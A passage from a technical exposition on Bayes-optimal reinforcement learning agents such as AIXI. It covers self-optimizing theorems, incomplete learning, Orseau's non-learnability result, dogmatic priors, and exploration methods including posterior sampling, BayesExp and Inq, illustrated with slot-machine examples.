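w(ν) · S(β, ν) ≤ Σ w(λ) · S(β, λ) ≤ Σ w(λ) · S(π, λ)

where the sums run over all environments λ in the class. The first step adds terms that are zero or positive. The second holds because β has the largest weighted value and therefore the smallest weighted shortfall. Dividing by w(ν) gives the key inequality:

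S(β, ν) ≤ (weighted shortfall of the rival) / w(ν)

Suppose the two environments have weights 0.9 and 0.1, and a rival falls 0.01 short of the best average in both. The rival's weighted shortfall is then 0.01, and β's is at most that. So β falls at most about 0.011 short in the first environment and at most 0.1 short in the second. It can't reach both limits at once, because its weighted shortfall would then be 0.02.

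Suppose that the rival's shortfall tends to zero in every environment as m grows. If the class is finite, its weighted shortfall tends to zero too. The same is true of an infinite class, but this is less immediate because the rival may learn some environments much more slowly than others. Some finite set of environments holds at least 99% of the total weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then once m is large enough for the rival's shortfall to be below 0.01 in each of these environments, its weighted shortfall is below 0.02, even if it gets no reward in the rest. The same argument works for any percentage below 100, so the weighted shortfall tends to zero. By the key inequality, β's shortfall then tends to zero in every environment.

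The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the class of environments is finite or countable and contains the true one, and that the prior gives every environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν). It also assumes that there is a policy πₘ for each deadline m such that, in every environment, the expected average reward of πₘ over m turns approaches the best possible as m grows. The policies for different deadlines can be unrelated, and the best possible average doesn't have to converge. Under these conditions, the Bayes-optimal policies βₘ are self-optimizing, meaning that their expected average reward also approaches the best possible in every environment in the class. If πₘ falls short of the best possible average by at most Δ(m) in every environment, then βₘ falls short by at most Δ(m)/w(ν) in ν.

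In Ryabko and Hutter's counterexample, no single policy is self-optimizing without a deadline, but a learner that knows the deadline m can succeed by running one test of about √m steps. The theorem therefore applies, so the Bayes-optimal policies with a deadline also succeed in every environment in the class.

The Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall may take a long time to become small. Suppose ν₀, in which action b never pays, has weight 1/2, and νₛ, in which b can start to pay after s uses of action a, has weight 2^(−s−1). The weighted shortfall of the learner with one test is about 2/√m after m steps. Environment ν₁₀ has weight 1/2048, so the theorem bounds the Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall there by about 2048 × 2/√m, which falls to 0.1 only after about 1.7 billion steps. The agent might do much better, but this can't be concluded from the theorem.

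### Removing the deadline

A fixed deadline m is awkward because the agent needs a different policy for each m. Hutter warns that letting the deadline move, for example by planning on turn k for a horizon of k², can lead to very poor performance. Discounting gives a single policy that applies at every step, so Hutter proves a second version of the theorem for discounted value.

This version compares values from the current history h onwards, and posterior weights replace the prior weights:

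shortfall of β in ν after h ≤ (posterior-weighted shortfall of the rival after h) / w(ν | h)

The inequality would be useless if the posterior weight of the true environment μ could shrink to zero. Hutter rules this out with the ratio w(μ)/w(μ | h), which equals ξ(h)/μ(h). When μ generates the data, the expected value of this ratio after the next turn is never above its current value, so a standard theorem of probability implies that the ratio converges to a finite number with probability 1. A standard bound also implies that μ's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

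The remaining condition is that the rival's shortfall must tend to zero on the same histories on which we judge the Bayes-optimal agent. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion" because its statement in Hutter's 2005 book is not explicit on this point. In Leike's restatement, the histories come from some policy π₀ acting in the true environment μ. If there are policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … such that, on these histories, the shortfall of πₜ at step t tends to zero in every environment of the class, then the shortfall of β in μ also tends to zero on these histories.

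To conclude that β is strongly asymptotically optimal, we need this condition to hold on the histories β itself generates, for every μ in the class. A rival being strongly optimal on its own histories isn't enough. A Bayes-optimal agent would make good use of records from a gambler who had tried both slot machines many times. But if the agent has pulled only B so far, a rival that takes over must start testing A. When the agent looks only a fixed number of turns ahead, those tests can lose a fixed share of the remaining value at every handover, so the rival's shortfall need not tend to zero.

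The version with a deadline doesn't have this problem. It counts all rewards from the first turn, and each policy generates its own history. The rival's total therefore reflects the rewards lost to exploring.

### Ergodic Markov decision processes

Hutter applies both versions to finite-state ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. For a deadline m, the rival acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were right.

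Random actions are enough because every state can be reached from every other. With ten states, two actions and a deterministic environment, a random walk gets from any state to any other within nine steps with probability at least 1/512. The number of visits to each state therefore grows in proportion to how long the agent explores.

If m is one million, the rival explores for 10,000 steps. Exploring gives up at most 1% of the total reward, and the resulting estimates are off by roughly 1/√10,000, or 1%, times a constant that depends on the environment. Both losses shrink like m^(−1/3), so making the deadline a thousand times longer makes them ten times smaller. The theorem therefore implies that the Bayes-optimal policies are self-optimizing for any countable class of these processes. If the class is finite, their shortfall shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/3).

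For the discounted version, the rival at step k explores from scratch for a while and then exploits what it has found. Because it ignores all earlier history, it works just as well after the Bayes-optimal agent's past as after any other agent's, which meets Leike's condition. The exploration must get longer as k grows, so that the estimates improve, but its share of the remaining discount weight must tend to zero. This is possible if the ratio γₖ₊₁/γₖ of successive discount weights tends to 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit.

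The weights 1/(k(k + 1)) qualify. At step one million, the next 1,000 steps hold about 0.1% of the remaining weight. Geometric weights don't qualify, because their effective horizon is fixed.

The Bayes-optimal policy with a growing horizon is strongly asymptotically optimal for every countable class of finite ergodic processes. Slot machines are processes with a single state, so a gambler with a prior on all pairs of rational odds eventually does as well as one who knows the odds. According to Hutter, earlier self-optimizing methods for ergodic processes were either designed by hand or Bayesian with a preset deadline. Bayesian policies with geometric discounting had not been self-optimizing.

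### What this settles, and what it leaves open

For countable classes of environments, the answer to Ryabko's question is yes when learners are judged by their average reward up to a known deadline. If any learner is optimal in the long run in every environment in the class, so is the Bayes-optimal learner, with any positive weights. This is simpler than the prediction theorem for KL divergence, where poorly chosen weights can make the mixture fail, because here the true environment itself has positive weight. The key inequality divides by that weight, so it gives no bound for environments the prior leaves out.

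The guarantee is also much weaker in finite time than the one for forecasting, because the bound is proportional to 1/w(ν) rather than log(1/w(ν)). For AIXI in an environment with a 50-bit description, the bound is the rival's weighted shortfall multiplied by about 10¹⁵.

The factor 1/w(ν) also applies to approximation error. If an agent comes within ε of the maximum mixture value, the proof adds ε to the rival's weighted shortfall, so the bound grows by ε/w(ν). To keep this extra term below 0.01 in an environment with a 50-bit description, ε must be below about 10⁻¹⁷.

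The theorem doesn't establish that a self-optimizing policy exists. Ryabko and Hutter's policy for countable classes of value-stable environments is one if we also assume that the best expected average over m turns tends to the best long-run average V*. Their policy's shortfall at deadline m then tends to zero, so the Bayes-optimal policies succeed as well.

No policy is self-optimizing in the average-reward sense over the class of all computable environments, because that class contains both versions of the heaven and hell example. AIXI's class also contains both, so the theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI over its full class. The theorem still applies to a Bayes-optimal agent with a smaller class, such as all finite ergodic processes with rational probabilities.

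Even when no self-optimizing policy exists, the Bayes-optimal agent learns the value of its own policy, because the mixture's forecasts converge to the truth for the actions the agent takes. Leike proves this for discounted rewards.

### How recent papers describe AIXI's optimality

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Hutter and Legg, gives the clearest recent statement of what AIXI achieves. It explains that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with Kolmogorov weights. It also says that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every individual environment, and that it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its surroundings. The claim about expected reward is accurate, but it amounts to the definition of a Bayes-optimal policy for one particular prior.

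Other papers use the older terms more loosely. Meulemans and colleagues and *Quantum AIXI* both call AIXI Pareto optimal and self-optimizing, without adding that it is self-optimizing only if a self-optimizing policy exists. Meulemans and colleagues do point out that AIXI is not strongly asymptotically optimal in general, although researchers once conjectured that it was.

In stating the theorem, Kim and Lee make explicit that a "historic policy" may have generated the data. If some policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments on the histories of a given historic policy, then AIXI is too. They prove that this does not hold for their own agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment.

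For example, suppose a gambler chooses one of two rooms in each round and then pulls a lever there. Room 1 has a lever that always pays one coin and another that never pays. Room 2 has a single lever that pays one coin 30% of the time. If the gambler has pulled the good lever on only a tenth of past visits to room 1, that room has earned an average of 0.1 coins per visit. An agent that predicts rewards from each room's past earnings alone will therefore prefer room 2. A Bayes-optimal agent can learn from the same record how each lever works, and will plan to enter room 1 and pull the good one.

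## Why a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring too soon

A Bayes-optimal agent experiments only while it expects better later choices to make up for the reward it loses by experimenting. If it plans a fixed number of steps ahead, a short run of bad luck can make that loss seem too large. The agent then stops experimenting and never gets the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

### A gambler who quits after an unlucky start

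In an invented example, a gambler chooses on each turn between a safe machine, which always pays half a coin, and a risky machine, which pays one coin with probability 0.8 in a good environment and 0.3 in a bad one. The gambler's prior gives each environment weight 1/2. Rewards are discounted geometrically with γ = 0.9, so the current turn always has 10% of the remaining discount weight.

The gambler starts with the risky machine, which pays 0.55 coins on average under the prior. Suppose the first three pulls fail. This has probability 0.2³ = 0.008 in the good environment and 0.7³ = 0.343 in the bad one, so the weight of the good environment falls to 0.008/0.351, or about 0.023.

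Now suppose, generously, that one more pull would reveal the true odds. That pull would pay 0.311 coins on average. Afterwards the gambler would get 0.8 coins per turn in the good environment, and 0.5 in the bad one by returning to the safe machine. The discounted value of this plan is

0.1 · 0.311 + 0.9 · (0.023 · 0.8 + 0.977 · 0.5) ≈ 0.487

The safe machine gives 0.5. A real pull reveals less than the full truth, so it is worth less than 0.487, and the gambler chooses the safe machine. The safe machine pays the same in both environments, so the weights don't change. The gambler therefore faces the same decision on the next turn and never goes back.

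In the good environment, the gambler quits in this way with probability at least 0.008 and then loses 0.3 coins per turn forever. A closer calculation shows that two failures at the start are enough to make the gambler quit, so the probability is at least 0.04. Later losing streaks raise it further.

The policy therefore fails every long-run standard. With probability at least 4%, its average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.8 and its discounted gap stays at 0.3, so it is neither self-optimizing nor weakly optimal. Its expected gap is always at least 0.012, so it isn't optimal in mean either.

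The prior gave the true environment a weight of 1/2, which would have been more than enough in passive prediction.

### Why a better prior doesn't help

A more optimistic prior lengthens the losing streak needed to make the gambler quit, but the gambler can still quit in the good environment. By the same calculation, another pull is worth at most 0.48 + 0.32w, where w is the current weight of the good environment, so the gambler is certain to quit once w is below 1/16. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the good environment by 2/7. Even if w starts at 0.999, eight failures in a row are enough to make the gambler quit, and in the good environment the first eight pulls all fail with a probability of about 1 in 400,000.

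A gambler who starts with w = 1 never quits the risky machine, even in the bad environment. One who starts with w = 0 never tries it. So every prior on these two environments fails in at least one of them.

Simple learners that keep exploring succeed in both environments. The gambler who reserves turns 1, 4, 9 and so on for experiments is self-optimizing and weakly optimal. To be strongly optimal, the gambler can instead try the risky machine with probability 1/√t on turn t and otherwise use the machine with the better record. This class of two environments therefore meets the condition in Ryabko's question, but no Bayes-optimal policy with this fixed discounting does as well as these learners, so the answer to his question is no for such policies.

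The argument extends to a risky machine whose odds p can be any number between 0 and 1, and to any fixed γ. There are two main cases:

- The prior gives some weight to odds below 1/2. Enough failures then concentrate the posterior near the lowest odds that the prior allows, and another pull is worth less than the safe machine. Every p below 1 produces such a streak with positive probability, so the gambler can fail whenever p is above 1/2. With a uniform prior and γ = 0.9, two initial failures are enough. If p is 0.6, this happens 16% of the time.
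- The prior gives no weight to odds below 1/2. The gambler then never leaves the risky machine, however often it fails to pay, and does badly whenever p is below 1/2.

The only exception is a prior that assigns probability 1 to p = 1/2. The gambler is then always indifferent between the machines, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and success depends entirely on how the gambler breaks ties. Otherwise, whether the prior is countable or smooth makes no difference.

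### Incomplete learning

Economists and statisticians call this problem incomplete learning. The economist Michael Rothschild described it in 1974, using the example of a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on its price. The shop treats two possible prices like two slot machines, and even if it experiments optimally, it can settle permanently on the worse price.

The 2019 survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* traces the later history. In 1992 Banks and Sundaram proved that incomplete learning has positive probability for general reward distributions when the prior has finite support. In 2000 Brezzi and Lai gave a simple proof that generalises both earlier results. The survey stresses that these results concern discounted rewards. John Gittins's optimal rule for slot machines with discounted rewards gives each machine a score based on its own record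 and picks the machine with the highest score. Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted form of this rule leads to complete learning.

*Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) shows that in continuous time, under suitable conditions, the agent learns the truth about a risky option in the long run if and only if it spends an unlimited amount of time on it. Simpler rules can also stop exploring too soon. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) gives the example of a greedy rule, which always picks the option that currently looks best.

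An agent can learn incompletely without losing any reward. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) considers a learner that draws a payout probability for each machine from its posterior and pulls the machine with the higher draw. If machines A and B both always pay and the learner starts with uniform priors, then after six pulls of A and two of B it will choose A next with probability 7/10. Its share of pulls on A can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, but it loses no reward because the machines are identical.

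### Orseau's theorem

The problem with slot machines depends on the fixed horizon, but in larger classes of environments, Bayes-optimal agents can fail even if their horizon grows. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. In 2010, Orseau refuted this for AIXI and for every Bayes-optimal agent with a static prior, which the designer fixes at the start and which changes only through Bayes' rule. Lattimore and Hutter note that the result holds even if the class contains only deterministic environments.

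Leike gives a short proof that works for any computable discount function. In environment μ, the agent can stay or explore. Staying gives a reward of 1/2. If the agent explores at step t, it gets no reward for a stretch long enough that at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight lies beyond it, then returns to where it began. A stretch starting at step 1,000 lasts 66 steps under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, and 999,000 steps under the weights 1/(k(k + 1)).

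Suppose the agent explores infinitely often in μ. Each time it explores, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t. Its estimate of that value converges to the true value, because it learns to predict the results of its own actions. So the estimate tends to zero on those steps.

But the estimate can't fall that far. Since μ is deterministic and fits all the data, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ). The agent could get 1/2 in μ by staying, so the estimate, which is the best value under the mixture, is always at least w(μ)/2. This contradicts the previous step, so there is a time t₀ after which the agent never explores.

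A second environment ν is identical to μ until t₀. From then on, exploring in ν leads to a reward of 1 on every step. The agent receives the same rewards in both environments, so it continues to stay, and its value in ν is 1/2 when it could be 1. This gap lasts forever, which rules out weak optimality as well as strong. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter's policy is weakly optimal in the class of all computable deterministic environments, so the condition in Ryabko's question holds for this countable class. It also holds under some discount functions whose horizon grows more slowly than time, because certain learners with added exploration are weakly optimal under those functions. Orseau's theorem therefore gives a second negative answer, which covers cases where a growing horizon would keep the gambler from stopping exploration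 too soon.

However, the proof needs a prior that gives positive weight to μ. The theorem covers every choice of positive weights on the whole class, but Ryabko's wording also allows a prior that leaves out most of the class. A short construction shows that this difference matters. Let π be Lattimore and Hutter's policy, and suppose there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards. For each n, define an environment that responds at random for n turns and gives zero reward afterwards. During those n turns every response is possible, but high rewards are more likely when the learner does what π would do. A finite table can list what π does in those n turns, so each of these environments is a mixture of finitely many computable deterministic ones.

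If the prior is placed on these components alone, for all n, then no history can rule all of them out, and π is always the best policy under the resulting mixture. So π is the only Bayes-optimal policy. This learner is Bayesian in form and weakly optimal throughout the class, but only because its prior encodes a policy that already works. The same trick is impossible in the example with two machines, because no environment in its class could encode a policy.

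### Why this doesn't contradict the self-optimizing theorem

The discounted self-optimizing theorem applies only if there are other policies whose shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero along the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent generates. Lattimore and Hutter describe a stricter form of the self-optimizing property, in which the shortfall must go to zero on every infinite history. A class of environments can have a strongly optimal learner without meeting either condition.

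The two-machine example is such a class. Suppose a rival takes over from the gambler who has quit, and pulls the risky machine on its first turn with probability q. In the bad environment, the chance of pulling the risky machine gives it a shortfall of at least 0.1 · 0.2 · q = 0.02q. In the good environment, the chance of using the safe machine instead gives it a shortfall of at least 0.03(1 − q). For any q, at least one of these bounds is 0.012 or more, so no rival can reduce its shortfall below 0.012 in both environments, however late it takes over. The theorem's condition therefore fails.

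If the horizon grows, these losses shrink to zero. Under the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), a single turn at step 2,000 carries 0.05% of the remaining weight. The gambler who gives the good environment a weight of 0.023 can then test the risky machine 50 times and will almost certainly learn the true odds. The test loses about 0.005 on average if the environment is bad, while the chance of finding the better machine adds about 0.007. Staying away forever is no longer optimal, so the gambler will eventually return.

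The version with a deadline gives the same result, because a gambler with a million turns can afford a thousand experiments.

A growing horizon doesn't help in Orseau's class, because the unrewarded stretch grows with the horizon. A rival that takes over must either explore and lose almost all the remaining value in μ, or stay and lose half the attainable value in some variant such as ν. The class contains both versions of heaven and hell, so the theorem with a deadline doesn't apply either.

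The crucial premise is therefore that, starting from whatever history the Bayes-optimal agent has produced, a learner can explore so that the reward it loses by exploring becomes negligible compared with its horizon. Finite ergodic Markov decision processes satisfy this premise when the horizon grows without limit.

### Dogmatic priors

In the examples so far, the agent stops exploring because it expects to gain little. A prior can also make exploration look disastrous. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct such a prior for any computable policy π. They call it dogmatic because the agent keeps following π to avoid "hell", a state with no further reward.

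The construction starts with AIXI's usual mixture ξ and adds an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy π. After the first deviation from π, this environment gives zero reward forever. The new mixture assigns weight 1/2 to this environment and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is small. These weights sum to less than 1, which AIXI's priors allow.

While the agent follows π, the two components make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. The punishing environment keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε), and ξ keeps ε/(1 + ε). The agent compares two options:

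- Deviating from π earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε).
- Continuing with π is worth whatever ξ predicts for π.

If ξ predicts a value above ε, following π is the only optimal action. With ε = 0.1, the punishing environment has about 91% of the weight, and deviating is worth at most 0.091. A gambler whose policy is to pull a machine that pays 30% of the time will keep pulling it as long as ξ predicts a value above 0.1, even if the other machine always pays. Leike and Hutter point out that such an agent can get stuck on any machine with a nonzero expected reward.

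Forecasting tasks are also affected if the agent's class includes reactive environments. Suppose π predicts only every third bit correctly, and each correct prediction earns a reward of 1. An agent with the dogmatic prior for π gets an average reward of 1/3, while one that guesses at random gets 1/2. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids the problem. Whenever π is about to be wrong, following it has an expected reward close to zero, so the agent has little to lose by deviating. Once it deviates and still receives a reward, it can rule out the punishing environment.

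The dogmatic prior leaves every environment with at least ε/2 of its old weight. With ε = 0.001, this adds at most 11 bits to the total forecasting error for any fixed policy, which is negligible in the long run. For an agent that acts, the same change in the prior can cause a permanent loss. Changing the universal machine therefore has only a limited effect on total forecasting error, whereas Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

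AIXI's top score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure also depends on AIXI and the measure using the same prior. An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure keeps the original prior. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum if the measure uses a prior chosen to suit it.

Leike and Hutter consider the universal machines behind these priors unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A definition could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but then the result would depend on the reference machine.

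Restricting the class of environments to finite ergodic Markov decision processes is a more reliable solution, provided the horizon grows without limit. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, the prior can still keep the agent on a bad policy.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy, even though it does not depend on the prior's weights.

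Suppose another policy did at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then choose different actions at some history that both can reach. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π, which first produces the observations and rewards in that history. If the agent then takes the action π would take, it gets a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it gets nothing. In this environment π does better than the other policy, which contradicts the assumption.

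The environment is computable even if π is not, because a program for it only needs to store one finite history and one action. The environment also has finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments than AIXI's.

In a small enough class of environments, Pareto optimality does exclude some policies. Suppose a gambler in the two-machine example tests the risky machine ten times and then stays with it only if most of the pulls failed. The opposite rule does better in both environments, so the gambler's policy is not Pareto optimal. But the class of all computable environments includes one where the risky machine fails most of its first ten tests and then pays forever, so the opposite rule no longer does better in every environment.

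### Whether stopping is a mistake

Defenders of Bayes-optimality can reply that it was never a guarantee of success in every environment. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI's optimality this way, as the highest expected reward under its prior. Orseau writes in the abstract of *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) that the agent's behaviour can be suboptimal in one sense but is "still the most rational one".

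The two-machine example supports this view. Among 1,000 gamblers, half of them in each environment, about 265 will quit after their first two pulls fail. Of these, 245 are in the bad environment and are right to quit, while only 20 are in the good one. The gamblers can't tell which group they belong to, and if all 265 pulled again, their average discounted reward would fall.

Insisting on exploration can lose much more than not exploring. In an example from Leike, one machine always pays 1 − ε coins, one of n others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and 100 turns, a Bayes-optimal gambler who considers each of the n others equally likely to be the best machine uses the first machine throughout and loses one coin compared with the best possible total. A gambler who searches until finding the best machine loses about 50 coins on average.

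Long-run standards also depend on distant rewards, which a fixed discount makes unimportant at the start. With γ = 0.9, all the turns after the first 100 together have less than 0.003% of the total weight, as judged on the first turn. A gambler who discounts this way has little reason on that turn to give up reward for information that would be useful on turn 1,000.

The strength of this defence depends on the prior. It works well for the 1,000 gamblers because their prior matches the actual proportion of good machines. Under a dogmatic prior, the same definition makes it optimal to stay with a poor machine forever, so the agent never collects the evidence that would show that the prior is wrong. Leike and Hutter therefore regard AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

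The defence also doesn't change the answer to Ryabko's question, because Ryabko asks for a learner that does well in every environment of the class. Leike and Hutter attribute the Bayes-optimal agent's failure to a lack of time. Because the agent discounts future rewards, it has to start exploiting what it knows as soon as possible, while its decisions still depend heavily on the prior, and it may never explore enough to correct the prior's bias.

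## Bayesian learners with added exploration

A Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring too soon still applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it no longer collects the evidence it needs. One remedy is to keep the countable prior and its posterior weights and change only how the agent chooses actions, so that it explores more. Meulemans and colleagues point to added exploration, such as posterior sampling, as a way to reduce AIXI's failures.

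### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling is also called Thompson sampling, after W. R. Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 for problems like the choice between slot machines. In 2010 Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested it for general environments, but their proof needed a finite class and strong extra assumptions. The version that Leike and colleagues analysed works for any countable class with positive weights. It uses a sequence of small numbers ε₁, ε₂, ε₃, … that decreases to zero, and repeats two steps:

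1. At step t, draw an environment ρ at random, using the posterior weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, until less than a share εₜ of the discount weight that remained at step t is left.

The earlier gambler chooses between a safe machine and a risky one that pays with probability 0.8 in the good environment and 0.3 in the bad one. With γ = 0.9 and εₜ = 0.1, each draw commits the gambler for 22 turns. If bad luck has cut the weight of the good environment to 0.023, a Bayes-optimal gambler never pulls the risky machine again. A gambler using posterior sampling still selects the good environment about once in 44 draws, and then pulls the risky machine 22 times.

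If the environment is good, a typical result is 18 wins and 4 failures, which raises the good environment's weight above 99.9%. If the environment is bad, a typical result is 7 wins and 15 failures. The good environment's weight then falls below one in a million, and the next test is probably a very long way off.

Leike and colleagues proved that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class that contains the true environment. The theorem holds for any positive prior weights and any discount function with a finite sum. It covers the class of all computable environments, for which Orseau showed that Bayes-optimal policies are not asymptotically optimal when the prior gives every environment in the class positive weight.

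### Why the draws supply enough evidence

Leike gives an informal explanation. Some environments have an optimal policy that also does well in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm. Environments that are too optimistic lose posterior weight when the learner follows their policies, because the rewards are lower than predicted. Environments that are too pessimistic may predict the results of their own policies correctly, but they lose weight when the learner draws the true environment and gets more reward than they predicted.

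This argument is easy to make precise if all the environments are deterministic. In random environments, bad luck can also explain disappointing rewards, so the general proof uses a different argument.

With probability 1, every posterior weight converges, and the weight of the true environment μ stays above zero. Eventually almost all the weight lies on a finite set of environments, each with a weight of at least some number w.

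Posterior sampling is a fixed, though randomised, policy, so the theory of passive prediction applies to the data it produces. For nearly every environment ρ that the learner is likely to draw, ρ and μ eventually assign almost the same probabilities to the learner's future experience. Let δ be the total variation distance between these two distributions.

**ρ and μ also nearly agree about the results of each other's optimal policies.** The learner follows the optimal policy of any given environment in the finite set with some probability. One effective horizon can run from one block into the next, so the learner may need to draw the same environment twice, which has probability at least w². Since ρ and μ disagree about the learner's future by at most δ, they disagree about the results of that policy by at most δ/w². With w = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.01.

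The argument fails at this point for a Bayes-optimal policy, which may give probability zero to the very actions that would reveal a disagreement.

**The drawn policy is therefore nearly optimal.** Let W(π, ν) be the discounted value of policy π in environment ν from the current history onwards, and let π_ν be the optimal policy for ν. Then

W(π_μ, μ) ≈ W(π_μ, ρ) ≤ W(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ W(π_ρ, μ)

The approximations hold because ρ and μ agree about both policies, and the inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. So the policy the learner has drawn does almost as well in the true environment as the best policy there.

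The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The number w depends on the history and can be extremely small, and the proof divides by its square. The proof also requires the true environment to have positive weight, so it does not extend directly to uncountable classes.

### Mistakes that keep coming back

A learner that is optimal in mean can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become improbable. Leike and colleagues give an example in which posterior sampling makes such mistakes. The learner gets a reward of 1/2 on every step it stays put. It can also take a two-step detour, during which it gets no reward. In environment k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., the detour leads to a reward of 1 from step k onwards. The example also includes one environment in which the detour never leads to a reward.

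Suppose this further environment is the true one. Each failed detour rules out only the environments in which the reward should already have been available, so the learner later draws others and tries again, infinitely often. After the first step of a detour, the best action is to turn back, but the learner is committed to its plan and carries on. With γ = 0.9, turning back is worth 0.45 and carrying on is worth at most 0.405. This gap of at least 0.045 recurs infinitely often, so posterior sampling is not strongly optimal.

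A short calculation gives the same result for the gambler in the bad environment. The weight of the good environment never reaches zero, so with probability 1 the gambler returns to test the risky machine infinitely often, each time for at least 22 turns. After the first pull of each test, the gap is about 0.18. If the gambler drew a new environment on every turn, an unlikely draw would affect only one pull. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing on every turn would make posterior sampling strongly optimal, under strong assumptions about the discount function.

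For average reward, the learner also has to be able to recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues conclude that, because posterior sampling is optimal in mean, in every environment of the class that is recoverable in the discounted sense its regret grows more slowly than the number of turns, provided the discount meets the conditions given earlier. These conditions exclude a horizon that grows in proportion to time, because with such a horizon a single exploratory block could take up a fixed share of all the turns so far.

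With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, by contrast, 90% of the weight remaining at step one million lies in roughly the next 4,600 steps, less than half a percent of the time elapsed. With these weights, the result covers finite Markov decision processes in which the learner can reach every state from every other, even if it sees only part of the current state.

Without recoverability, even a policy that knows the environment can have regret proportional to time, because discounting can lead it to give up large later rewards for small early ones. In the heaven and hell example, posterior sampling with equal weights has a one-half chance of going to hell, yet it counts as optimal in mean.

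### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) has separate phases for exploring and exploiting, and chooses between them based on how much is left to learn. It measures this by expected information gain, the amount by which the learner expects the entropy of its posterior weights to fall. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is one bit for two equally likely environments and zero when the learner is certain.

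In Leike's description, BayesExp computes the largest expected information gain that any policy could achieve within one effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold εₜ, which slowly falls to zero, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy and checks again.

The gambler who gives the good environment a weight of 0.023 has about 0.16 bits of entropy, and 22 pulls of the risky machine would remove about 0.15 bits. This reduction stays the same while the gambler plays the safe machine, but the threshold keeps falling. The gambler must start testing the risky machine by the time the threshold reaches 0.1.

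Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal in every countable class, including classes of random environments, if the effective horizon never shrinks and the horizon divided by the threshold εₜ grows more slowly than time. Suitable thresholds exist whenever the horizon itself grows more slowly than time.

The condition is easy to interpret if the prior has finite entropy, because the learner's total expected information gain can't exceed that entropy. With an entropy of 10 bits, the expected number of bursts before the threshold falls to 0.01, averaged over the prior, is at most 1,000. With γ = 0.9, each burst lasts at most 44 steps, so together they take at most 44,000 steps on average. If the threshold takes ten million steps to fall that far, exploration takes up less than half a percent of those steps on average.

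BayesExp explores more thoroughly than posterior sampling, but not always usefully. Suppose the casino adds a third machine, which pays either 20% or 40% of the time. Posterior sampling never pulls it because it is never the best machine, while BayesExp pulls it to learn the odds. Leike therefore calls posterior sampling's exploration more reward-oriented.

### How Inq can be strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later proved in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that a randomised policy can be. Their agent is called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner.

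Inq explores by means of expeditions. An expedition of length m is the plan for m steps with the largest expected information gain, G. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of every length that start now, and also those that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. For each one, it takes the action that the expedition prescribes with probability

min( 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G )

where η is a fixed positive constant. With the remaining probability, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. There are at most m possible starting points for each length m, so the total probability of exploring is at most 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + …, which equals 1.

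If η = 1 and information is measured in bits, the gambler with a weight of 0.023 on the good environment expects to gain 0.017 bits from one pull of the risky machine. One-step expeditions alone therefore lead to a test on 1.7% of turns. Longer expeditions are much rarer, because Inq decides separately at each step whether to continue. Each step of a three-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/36, so Inq completes such an expedition from a given starting point with a probability of at most 1/46,656.

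The proof relies on the finite entropy of the prior. If the probability of following m-step expeditions stayed above a fixed level for some m, Inq would complete infinitely many of them, and the expected information gain would add up to more than the prior's entropy. So this probability tends to zero, and therefore the expected gain G does too. When even the most informative m-step plan has almost no expected information gain, the mixture must already predict the results of every such plan accurately, including plans that Inq does not follow.

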